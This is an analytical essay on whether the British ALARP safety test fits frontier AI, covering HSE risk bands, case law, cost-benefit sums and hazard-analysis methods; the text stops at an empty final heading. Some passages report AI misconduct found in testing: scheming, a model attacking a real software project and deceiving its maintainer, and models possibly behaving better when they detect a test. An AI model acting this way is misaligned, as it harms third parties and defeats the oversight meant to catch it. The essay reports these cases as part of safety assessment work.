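# Critiques of the ALARP Principle for Fast-Changing and Poorly Understood AI

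## The ALARP test and why it is proposed for AI

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". British regulators and courts use it as a test of how much safety is enough. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The law puts this obligation on a duty holder, usually an employer, and allows some residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the chosen safeguards are in place. The test comes from coal mining and now applies to nuclear power stations, chemical works and railways. Since 2023, a few writers have recommended it for artificial intelligence, including frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

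The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes hazards from risks. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will, combined with how bad the harm would be. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, gives the example of water on a staircase. The water is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people use the stairs and how badly they are likely to fall. With a frontier model, the hazard might be an ability to coach someone through making a nerve agent, and the risk would depend on who can access the model and how often users can get past its refusals.

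### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test took its modern form in 1949, after an accident at Marine Colliery. Joseph Edwards, a timberman, was walking along one of the mine's passageways when a mass of material fell from the side wall and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay with no timber or lining to support it, and it contained a hidden defect, a slippery surface left by a fossilised tree.

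The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and held them liable if they failed, unless they could prove that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Board argued that the wall had looked strong and firm, and that if it had to support this road it would have to support every road in every mine, which nobody could afford. The Court of Appeal rejected this all-or-nothing choice because only some roads needed support. It was worse for the Board that, according to a summary of the case by the legal-advice body CASCAIDr (2017), its officials had never considered whether supporting this road was practicable, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support.

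Lord Justice Asquith described the calculation that the Board should have made. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice that a safety measure would require, whether in money, time or trouble. If there is a "gross disproportion" between them, so that the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner may leave the measure out. The owner has to prove this disproportion, using a calculation made before the accident.

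This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Stephen Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing*, a history of English negligence law, calls it a disproportionate-cost test and contrasts it with a rule that compares costs and benefits at the margin. A precaution that costs £101 and averts £100 of expected harm is optional under the marginal rule but compulsory under *Edwards*. Gilles finds what is probably the same test in *Bolton v Stone*, which the Court of Appeal heard less than a year later. A cricket ball had flown out of a ground and hit a woman in the road, and Lord Justice Jenkins observed that if a club cannot play without foreseeable danger to passers-by, it can in the last resort stop using the ground. The House of Lords later reversed the decision, mostly because it thought the danger too remote to be reasonably foreseeable. Jenkins's reasoning is still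 useful for AI because it counts giving up the activity as a possible precaution.

### The 1974 Act and the three bands

Parliament made the idea general law in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which followed the Robens report on workplace safety. Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety specialists shorten to SFAIRP. Section 3(1) extends the duty to other people whom the business may affect. This second duty is the closer model for AI, because few of the people a frontier model could harm would work for its developer. HSE treats SFAIRP and ALARP as the same test, though some safety engineers disagree.

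The general duties contain no figures for how much risk is too much. HSE later supplied some, first for nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised in 1992). HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), known as R2P2, extended the scheme to hazards of every kind. This tolerability framework sorts risks into three bands.

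| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The duty holder reduces the risk or stops, whatever the benefits, save for exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The duty holder shows that any further reduction would involve a grossly disproportionate sacrifice |
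| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Current codes and good practice are normally enough |

HSE uses "tolerable" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech. People tolerate a risk in this sense when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further as that becomes possible. An acceptable risk is one they would take more or less as it is.

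The upper limits seldom affect decisions. Even in construction, the yearly death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. HSE uses a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, and treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing fifty or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE derived that figure from a study of the installations at Canvey Island, and warns that it may not hold for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. It may not hold for language models either, since they have even less in common with a chemical works.

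The duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies in all three bands, so the bands mainly determine how much HSE expects of the duty holder. The more serious the risk, the more the duty holder must spend in proportion to it. Just below the upper limit, HSE expects considerable effort even for a marginal improvement. Near the bottom, further spending may not be worthwhile. For major-hazard sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the regulations on major accident hazards) adds that a duty holder cannot demonstrate ALARP for a risk in the top band and must act almost regardless of cost.

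Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. An inspector compares the safeguards on site with good practice, meaning the safeguards that HSE accepts as meeting the duty in a known type of case. HSE decides what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, unions, suppliers and professional bodies, and it draws on approved codes, official guidance and published standards. Good practice is a minimum, regardless of the risk estimate in a particular case. If it calls for a guard on a machine, the guard is required even when the machine runs only briefly. HSE's working assumption is that the right balance between cost and risk was found when the practice was formally approved, so each employer need not work it out again.

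Where a new technology has no relevant good practice, HSE's instruction is to follow existing practice as far as it goes, ask what more the duty holder could do, and presume that the duty holder will do it. The risk is compared with the sacrifice from first principles only after these steps, using professional judgement where the answer is plain and formal cost-benefit analysis where it is not. For example, HSE considers it plain that spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, and that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Most real cases fall between these two, and HSE admits that it has no simple formula for them.

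### A worked sum

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost £40 million, and a new shut-off system would remove that chance for the plant's remaining 25 years. The £40 million could represent forty deaths, since HSE in 2001 valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, a figure it took from road-safety appraisal. This figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, not that a life has a price of £1 million. A full calculation would also include the cost of the wrecked plant and the emergency.

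The benefit of the shut-off system is the yearly chance of the accident, times its cost, times the number of years:

1/100,000 × £40,000,000 × 25 = £400 × 25 = £10,000

Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the plant would buy the system at any price up to £10,000. ALARP requires more, because the duty holder may refuse only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Analysts often express this as a disproportion factor, a multiplier on the benefit. With a factor of 10, the plant must spend up to £100,000, so it has to buy the system at £90,000 but may decline at £150,000.

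The factor of 10 is only an illustration. R2P2 prescribes no number, so the size of the bias towards safety has to be argued case by case. In a set of slides on ALARP, UKOPA (2006), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, said the factor is rarely more than about 30, which would raise the ceiling here to £300,000. The calculation also does not adjust for the passage of time. HSE's conventions in 2001 discounted future costs and benefits by 6% a year while raising the value of safety by 4% a year as incomes grew. These conventions reduce the £10,000 here to about £7,900.

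HSE also has rules for counting costs. The duty holder may include the cost of installing, running and maintaining the system, plus any production lost because of it, but must subtract any savings it brings. The duty holder may not count the cost of a deluxe version where a standard one would do. Ability to pay is also irrelevant, so a struggling company must take the same precautions as a rich one.

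That calculation depends on four inputs. The first is a list of hazards that includes this accident. The second is an estimate of how far the system would reduce the risk, in this case from 1 in 100,000 to zero (UKOPA's slides suggest assuming complete elimination as the simplest approach). The third is a list of options that includes the shut-off system and, by Jenkins's reasoning, should also include closing the plant. The fourth is the 25-year period, and multiplying by 25 is valid only if the plant stays as it was assessed for that long. Critics of ALARP for AI attack one or another of these inputs, or the disproportion factor that multiplies the result.

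The inputs are uncertain in old industries too. HSE's advice on cost-benefit analysis accepts that duty holders are likely to know little about how often an accident would happen or how many people it would kill, and asks them to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes. If the true chance in the example is 1 in 10,000, the ceiling rises from £100,000 to £1 million and the measure quoted at £150,000 becomes compulsory. A tenfold error in the estimate can therefore reverse the decision. A plant operator with decades of records for pumps and valves is much more likely to avoid such an error than the developer of a model that nobody has used before.

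### Who wants ALARP for AI

One proposal came out of the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's draft required providers to reduce the risks of "high-risk" AI, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, "as far as possible". The European Parliament preferred "as far as technically feasible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommends ALARP as a possible alternative to both. It argues that under the Commission's approach, a vaguely defined "state of the art" would in practice determine how much risk society bears, with no principle behind it. ALARP would make costs and benefits explicit. Many people already understand it, and there is a body of case law on what is reasonable.

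The case-law argument is weaker in the EU than in the UK, since no court there has to follow Edwards. The Commission had also earlier sued the United Kingdom, arguing that "so far as is reasonably practicable" diluted an absolute duty in European workplace law, but the Court of Justice dismissed the claim in 2007. Still, the paper identifies a real difficulty. Taken literally, a duty to reduce risk as far as possible has no stopping point short of abandoning the system. Somebody will therefore invent one, and it is better to have one that people can argue about.

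Frontier developers have mostly used criteria other than ALARP. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists ALARP among the techniques in IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, but reports that AI companies tend instead to set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which particular safeguards become necessary. Many also rely on marginal risk, the difference a model makes to risk relative to some baseline, though they disagree about the baseline. Neither method determines whether a developer has done enough. A capability threshold triggers a safeguard but doesn't show whether a second one would be worthwhile. With a marginal-risk comparison, a developer can justify releasing a dangerous model because a similar one is already on sale. Under ALARP, the developer has to consider what else it could do and what that would cost, even when a competitor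 has done less.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) approaches ALARP through the safety case, a safety engineering method in which developers make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and several AI companies have since adopted the term. Feakins and colleagues think the companies and their researchers have dropped much of the method. AI developers typically argue, once the model exists, that tests have found nothing dangerous enough to stop its release, whereas an aircraft engineer argues from decisions made throughout design and manufacture as well as from tests. They want AI developers to identify hazards early, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the residual risk and why, using ALARP as the rule for accepting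 it.

In one of their examples, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remaining scheming may be residual risk that the developer accepts. But those percentages are rates of behaviour in tests. To use them in a calculation like the one above, someone would have to estimate how often the behaviour leads to harm in use, and how much harm. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, noting that other industries derive their detailed safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI does not yet have.

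### Does ALARP help with unbounded losses?

Feakins and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that ALARP "ameliorates" a problem with how conventional risk assessment handles extreme harms. A conventional assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the severity of human extinction or the permanent loss of human control appears to be infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, gives infinity, so even a negligible chance that releasing a model leads to such an outcome outweighs everything else in the assessment. A model with a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the world is rated exactly as bad as one with a one-in-ten chance. They reason that ALARP helps because a risk owner who finds further reduction grossly disproportionate to the improvement may choose to deploy anyway.

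It is hard to see how the gross disproportion rule could handle an infinite loss. Suppose a safeguard reduces the probability of the catastrophe by a small amount *d*, the loss is *L*, and the disproportion factor is *k*. ALARP then requires the developer to spend up to *k* × *d* × *L*. If *L* is infinite, so is this limit, however small *d* is, and no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every safeguard that reduces the probability at all, including the one Jenkins had in mind, which is to stop. If stopping also carries a small chance of the same catastrophe, say because a more careless company takes the lead, then the expected loss is infinite either way and the test gives no answer. The gross disproportion rule makes the problem slightly worse, if anything, because it multiplies a quantity that was already infinite.

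The difficulty goes away if the loss has a finite value. Eight billion deaths at HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million each come to £8 quadrillion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is then worth £8 million, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer must spend up to £80 million on it. That answer is usable, but only because of the finite value, which would have removed the difficulty for ordinary expected-value reasoning just as well. The value is also hard to defend. HSE's £1 million reflects what people will pay to slightly reduce their own chance of dying in an accident that most others survive. Nobody derived it for an event with no survivors, and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

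Perhaps the proposal is meant more loosely, but it would still treat extinction as a bounded loss. HSE allows duty holders to make many ALARP judgements without numbers, so a risk owner could look only at the next available safeguard and reject it because it costs a great deal and achieves very little. People do reason like this, often sensibly. But calling a cost grossly disproportionate to a small reduction in the chance of extinction implies a limit on how bad extinction would be. Leaving that limit unstated makes the judgement harder for others to check.

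Besides the cost test, British regulators have two ways of handling extreme outcomes. One is to refuse the risk. The first test in HSE's nuclear document is whether a risk is so great, or its outcome so unacceptable, that society must refuse it altogether. HSE also noted in R2P2 that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, and that society rejects some hazards because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood". On that view, a credible path to extinction belongs in the top band, and regulators would refuse it without doing the ALARP calculation.

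The other way is to set a cut-off on probability. In HSE's simplified reactor example, the main pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. Both fail together about once in 10 million years, which the assessor judges remote enough to need no further precautions, unless a single event could disable both. A cut-off like this would stop tiny chances from dominating the assessment, but it depends on failure rates that engineers took from operating experience, experiments and analysis. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system escaping human control.

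The objection does not apply to catastrophes of limited size, which are the subject of much work on frontier safety. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework Feakins and colleagues discuss at length, define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Five thousand deaths at £1 million each is £5 billion. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of such an event by 1 in 10,000 is worth £500,000 a year, and with a factor of 10 the developer must pay up to £5 million a year for it. The arithmetic is no harder than it was for the chemical plant, but it is difficult to know that the event belongs on the list of hazards and that the safeguard lowered its chance by 1 in 10,000.

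## Hazards that no one has identified yet

An assessor can weigh a hazard only after someone has identified it, and British regulators accept that some hazards will be missed. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guided inspectors of chemical plants and other major-hazard sites, limits the ALARP duty to the risk from "reasonably foreseeable hazardous events". The document is no longer in force, and HSE is reviewing the more general ALARP guidelines it gave inspectors in 2001. The limit does not depend on either document, because the courts have independently set a similar one.

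### What the courts count as foreseeable

In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the prosecutor must first prove that an employer exposed someone to a risk. The employer must then prove, under section 40, that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Judges have disagreed about the stage at which foreseeability matters, and the answer would affect any company whose product does something nobody expected.

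*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned a dumper truck driver who died on a construction project. Nobody established how the accident happened, and a note on the case by the law firm CMS lists the absence of any risk assessment among the project's failings. The House of Lords held that the prosecutor did not have to identify what the employers had done wrong, because an injury at work is usually enough evidence that a risk existed. Lord Hope added that the Act covers only material risks, which "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against", and not those that are "trivial or fanciful".

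A trial judge took that last phrase to mean that a risk counts only if it was foreseeable. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), holding that a risk exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. A nine-year-old boy had leaned through the gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the far side of the pillar, and the opening gate crushed him. The director of the company that automated the gate had seen the gap but had not recognised it as a hazard. Putting the button there was common practice, and no standard forbade it. The court allowed the prosecution to continue, and in its view foreseeability could matter only to the employer's defence.

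Two years later, the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd* (2011) gave foreseeability a larger role. Mrs Baker had worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, where noise of about 85 decibels slightly damaged her hearing between 1971 and 1989. An official code of practice from 1972 had set the limit at 90. She sued under the Factories Act 1961, which required workplaces to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The judges held by three to two that her employer had not broken the Act, because a court must judge safety by "the knowledge and standards of the time". Lord Mance reasoned that an unchanging standard would in practice mean judging past conditions by the view of safety current when the case came to court. According to the court's summary, the two dissenters thought that a workplace could be unsafe even if no one had foreseen the danger, and that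 foreseeability mattered only in deciding what was reasonably practicable.

*Baker* is an imperfect guide to unknown hazards because people had known for more than a century that loud noise causes deafness. They were unsure how much harm moderate noise did.

Later in 2011, the Court of Appeal applied *Baker* to the 1974 Act in *R v Tangerine Confectionery*. According to The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine*, a worker in a sweet factory was removing trays from a machine to clear a blockage, which happened regularly, when the machine restarted and killed him. The company argued unsuccessfully that it could not have foreseen his inexplicable decision to go in without isolating the machine. Lord Justice Hughes accepted that the foreseeability of danger is relevant to whether a risk exists, but held that prosecutors need not prove that the actual accident was foreseeable.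 HSE's *Evidential stage*, its guidance on approving prosecutions, takes the same position.

In discussing the cost test, Hughes conceded much of what critics of ALARP need for their argument. He found it difficult to see how anyone could practicably avoid an unforeseeable danger, but he also held that the Act obliges employers "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". The solicitor Michael Veal, whose firm acted in the case, quotes both remarks in *Controlled risks*. He concludes that employers need do nothing about wholly unforeseeable risks, and then asks how many risks really are.

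Whether a risk is foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. An employer can foresee that somebody will get caught in moving machinery without foreseeing that a particular man will skip the isolation procedure on a particular shift. The court used the broad description. Anyone can likewise foresee that a capable model with internet access might do unauthorised damage. Most AI hazards are foreseeable when described that broadly, so few would escape the duty altogether. The difficulty would instead arise in the cost test, because a description broad enough to make a hazard foreseeable is usually too vague for a developer to estimate the hazard's probability or decide which safeguard to buy.

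### An unlisted hazard counts as zero

In a calculation like the one for the chemical plant, a hazard that is missing from the list has no estimated chance and adds nothing to the benefit. A safeguard that works only against that hazard will therefore look like a waste of money, however cheap it is. (R2P2 distinguishes this kind of ignorance from uncertainty about a known risk.)

Under HSE's withdrawn guidance, if neither the inspectors nor the operator can identify any further measures that look worthwhile, "then the risks are ALARP". Two identical plants could therefore receive different verdicts because one had a more imaginative safety team. The same guidance requires operators to keep reviewing their risks as knowledge advances, but this can prevent an accident only if the new knowledge arrives in time.

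Feakins and colleagues object to developers calling a system safe because tests found nothing wrong. They also think it is unclear which hazardous events developers should look for. One of their examples is goal misspecification, in which a developer trains a model towards an aim other than the intended one. Some frameworks consider only catastrophes, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether this flaw becomes a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars. If so, a developer could leave it off the list of hazards while it was causing minor problems, when it would be easiest to study.

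The objection is weaker against safeguards that work even when no one has identified the hazard. In *Edwards*, nobody needed to know about the fossilised tree to prevent the death, because timber holds up a wall whatever is wrong behind it. Similarly, a developer can cut a model off from the internet, limit its access to files or release it to a few users at first without knowing exactly what it might do.

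General safeguards also have to pass the cost test. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), which the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Baker*, a man died when a mine roof fell because of a rare geological condition that nobody knew how to detect. The House of Lords rejected the argument that the owner should have propped every roof. Lord Reid noted that the danger was very rare, and that props would have been costly, would not have given anything like complete protection, and would have created a false sense of security.

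An incomplete list distorts this comparison. Suppose isolating a developer's test machines from the internet would cost £3 million, and the developer values the isolation at £200,000, counting only the hazards on its list. With a disproportion factor of 10, it must spend up to £2 million, so it may decline. If protection against unlisted hazards is worth another £200,000, the limit is really £4 million and the isolation is compulsory. Omissions from the list will usually make a general safeguard look worse than it is. They can occasionally make it look better, since a safeguard may create unlisted hazards of its own, such as the false sense of security that Lord Reid described.

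A developer could correct for this by adding an allowance for unlisted hazards, perhaps by doubling the benefit of any general safeguard. That seems better than counting those hazards as zero. But someone has to choose the size of the allowance, and in this example the developer would not have to adopt the safeguard if the allowance were under £100,000.

### How much searching is reasonably practicable?

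Defenders of ALARP can reply that the duty includes looking for hazards, so a developer is not free to leave its list short. Case law supports them. A 1968 judgment, which the UK Supreme Court treated as common ground in *Baker*, requires employers to keep "reasonably abreast" of developing knowledge and not to be too slow to apply it. In a 1984 case about deafness in shipyards, Mr Justice Mustill extended the principle to employers who show no initiative in seeking out facts that are not obvious. The Coal Board lost *Edwards* partly because it had never considered the question.

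There is evidence that AI developers could do more to identify hazards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Many companies' safety frameworks also focus more on a model's capabilities and tendencies than on the tools, access and settings people give it. The paper classes both gaps as failures to apply existing methods, but it treats unknown risks and unprecedented events as a challenge to the methods themselves. More effort would help developers find the neglected hazards but might do little to reveal the unknown ones.

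The courts have also limited how far an employer must search. Mustill added that a court should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow". In *Baker*, Lord Mance objected to a rule that would have made employers hire experts to measure a risk when current standards did not expect it. The duty to search therefore depends heavily on what others in the industry do. That makes some sense for hundreds of knitting factories, none of which could be expected to run its own research programme on hearing, but less for frontier AI, where a handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge and set the industry's customs. If they all do little searching, each can defend itself by citing the others' practice.

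Employers who know more than average about a hazard have stricter duties, so a company that investigates a hazard can become liable before a competitor that does not. Two of the companies in *Baker* understood the danger of moderate noise by early 1983, and the UK Supreme Court held that they were potentially liable from 1985, five years earlier than ordinary employers. The law reduces the advantage of staying ignorant by holding employers to what they ought to know as well as what they do know. For a new technology, though, what a developer ought to know is in dispute.

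ALARP could in principle settle the amount of searching in the same way as anything else, by treating a search as a safety measure and weighing its cost against its benefit. Suppose that a round of tests costs £2 million, and that the model might have a flaw which creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £5 billion catastrophe during its year of service. If the tests found the flaw, the developer could remove it at almost no cost. Finding it is then worth

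1/1,000 × £5,000,000,000 = £5,000,000

or £50 million with a disproportion factor of 10. The developer must run the tests if there is at least a 4% chance that the flaw exists and that the tests will find it, because 4% of £50 million is £2 million. If the flaw creates only a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, finding it is worth £500,000 with the same factor, and the developer could skip the tests even if they were certain to succeed.

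The calculation is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, and it works only if somebody can estimate the 4%. A developer could do so from earlier results. If each of the last ten weeks of testing turned up a new kind of dangerous behaviour, the eleventh probably will too. If the last ten turned up nothing, further similar testing looks less worthwhile, but the tests may have found nothing because they were poor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will, and that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the results. Results from one model may also be a poor guide to its successor.

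Another approach is to scale the search to the worst that could happen, regardless of how many hazards it finds. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, reads the British cases as requiring employers to identify any foreseeable hazard and analyse it in proportion to its potential consequences. Miller regards numerical predictions of rare accidents as guesswork, so in Miller's view a missing 4% would not matter. For a frontier model that could contribute to thousands of deaths, the rule implies a very thorough search. But it sets no point at which the search may end, and Miller accepts that for many risks, proving that every reasonable measure is in place could take an unreasonable amount of analysis.

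So the reply works against a developer that has barely looked for hazards, but it is unclear what ALARP requires of one that has looked hard and found none. In that case, a court would probably ask what comparable companies had done.

### Have recent models surprised their developers?

An incomplete list of hazards would matter less if AI models changed slowly and behaved as expected, but recent evidence shows very fast change. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, its hardest level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The tier was revised between the two scores, but revisions cannot explain a gap of that size.

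These scores do not prove that the improvement was unforeseeable. Developers were trying to raise them, and the direction of change was obvious. Showing that the result was a surprise would require comparing it with forecasts made in July 2025. Solving mathematics problems is also not a hazard, and a high score does not measure how much better the same model became at anything dangerous.

The scores do show how quickly an assessment can go out of date. Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in fourteen months, less than the two years that the judges in *Baker* allowed ordinary employers to introduce ear protection after the danger became generally known. A court might not allow an AI developer two years, since it would consider what was reasonable in the circumstances. But a list of hazards compiled for the best models of July 2025 would have described much weaker systems than those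 in use by the end of the following summer.

An AI system's behavior can surprise people, as can its abilities. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

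Under the reasoning in *Tangerine*, this hazard was probably foreseeable. A model with hacking skills, internet access and no cyber safeguards could obviously attack something real, even if nobody had predicted the target or the deception. The incident is better evidence that people can fail to control foreseeable hazards than that some AI hazards are unforeseeable. Much of the danger came from access and settings, which companies examine less closely than capabilities in their frameworks. A single test under those conditions also gives no estimate of how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

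When the institute replayed the scenario in follow-up work, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the same model often said that attacking would be harmful, so an assessor who relied on interviews with it would have had reason to leave the hazard off the list. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays but more often said that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may partly reflect awareness of the test.

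### Hazard analysis from engineering

Engineers have methods for finding hazards that nobody has seen yet. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a plant and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each important quantity. "No flow" in a cooling pipe prompts the team to ask what could stop the flow and what would follow. Failure mode and effects analysis breaks a system into parts and asks how each could fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that such methods are hard to apply to frontier AI because they were designed for bounded, predictable systems. HAZOP, for example, looks for departures from the designer's intention, but a general-purpose model has no single intended output to depart from.

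The paper also describes attempts to adapt the methods. In one, analysts start with features of the model, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and the tools it can use, and trace how each might lead to harm. In another, they start with a harm and work backwards to its causes. This suits uncertain situations but works poorly for feedback effects such as competition between developers. Published catalogues of AI risks can also reduce blind spots, though they may look more complete than they are. Databases of past AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicised events rather than the most likely or most severe.

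Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, seems better suited to AI because it looks for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. The analyst names the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when needed, happens when it should not, comes at the wrong time, or stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen.

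Suppose an engineer can suspend an AI agent when a monitoring program raises an alarm. The engineer might never suspend it, might suspend it partway through a delicate repair, might suspend it only after data has leaked, or might restart it before finding the cause. A late suspension could result from a slow monitor, an engineer who has learned to ignore false alarms, or an agent that works faster than anyone can follow. Analysts can identify these problems without understanding the model's internal workings, which is useful when nobody understands them.

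*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published safety argument about a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. Mylius listed unsafe control actions and traced some of them to their causes, including some that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius recommends STPA as a check on capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures.

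That evidence is useful, but it concerns new causes of a loss that somebody had already named, because the leak was in the scenario from the start. STPA would not have identified leaks as a harm, or found other harms that were missing from the initial list of losses. STPA also depends on the analyst's diagram, which may omit connections that a model creates by opening an account with an outside service or persuading a stranger to help.

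STPA also shows how something could go wrong, but it doesn't estimate how often it will, and the cost test needs that estimate. A developer would still need the probability that an engineer suspends the agent too late to calculate how much to spend on a faster alarm. The developer could use professional judgement instead, though many AI safeguards are too new to have a service record to judge by.

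A full analysis is also expensive. Miller, writing about industrial plant, thinks STPA has to concentrate on relevant scenarios to be worth its cost. Earlier accidents can show plant engineers which scenarios are relevant, but an AI developer may have to run the analysis to find out. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the work. If they can, searching becomes cheaper and developers have less excuse for stopping early. People would still need to check the results, since Claude Mythos 5 could recognise an attack as harmful when asked and yet carry out the same kind of attack during a task.

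## How HSE's decision rules treat uncertainty and precaution

HSE's main answer to the criticism that ALARP needs well-understood risks is in R2P2, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions. HSE accepted that regulators had already tackled the most obvious dangers, such as unguarded machinery and dust in mines, and that the newer ones were harder to define. With biotechnology, for example, scientists only partly understood the processes that might cause harm, so regulators often had to act on limited data. HSE's general rule is that controls should reflect the nature of the uncertainty and err on the side of safety. R2P2 also contains a fairly detailed procedure for applying this rule, which can be tried on an AI hazard.

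### A possibility of danger

The procedure depends on a broad meaning of "risk". When the harm would be very serious, or its likelihood is very uncertain, HSE may consider the consequences alone. Some people challenged this approach, perhaps because the 1974 Act mentions risks but not hazards.

HSE's reply relies on a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum. Cooling towers at one of the museum's buildings contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal held that "risks" in section 3 of the Act means a possibility of danger, and that requiring actual danger would severely weaken an essential part of the law. HSE concluded that employers must properly address anything that presents a possibility of danger, perhaps especially when nobody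 is sure how likely the harm is.

The ruling does not cover purely theoretical dangers. Doctors already knew what harm the bacteria could cause, and the doubt was whether they would reach anyone. People may doubt that a new AI model can cause the harm at all. In 2008, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster whose pupil had died after an accident on playground steps, because a risk has to be real and not hypothetical or fanciful. A prosecutor who relied on speculation about AI might lose for the same reason. HSE has more freedom when it proposes regulations, because it can consider more factors than the Act requires of employers.

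### Ignorance and three kinds of uncertainty

HSE distinguishes ignorance from uncertainty. People are ignorant when they are unaware of something that affects the risk, such as a hazard they have not identified. They are uncertain when they have identified the relevant factors but cannot say precisely how likely the harm is or what form it would take. HSE describes three kinds of uncertainty.

Knowledge uncertainty comes from sparse statistics or random errors in experiments. Suppose 20 novices try to plan a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help, and three succeed. The success rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Analysts can test how much their conclusion depends on the true figure, and a larger trial would narrow the interval.

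Modelling uncertainty concerns whether the assessor has represented the process correctly. HSE's example is a crack growing in the wall of a pressure vessel, where engineers must decide how the material and its stress history affect the growth rate. For the AI trial, the equivalent question is whether someone who can plan a procedure on paper could carry it out in a laboratory. Recruiting more novices would not answer that. HSE addresses modelling uncertainty mainly through peer review and openness to rival explanations. Where nobody can test these explanations rigorously, it falls back on expert judgement, and confidence in the result depends on how the assessor chose the experts and dealt with their biases.

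The third kind of uncertainty is limited predictability. Some systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that two of them can start in apparently the same state and end up in different ones. Language models have a similar problem because they are sensitive to how a prompt is worded. HSE describes this kind of uncertainty but offers no specific remedy for it.

HSE also points out that learning more about a risk does not necessarily reduce it. Engineers who frequently inspect a critical component may learn more about when it will fail, but it will still fail unless somebody repairs it. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on testing a model for dangerous abilities makes nobody safer until it acts on the results.

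### When precaution applies

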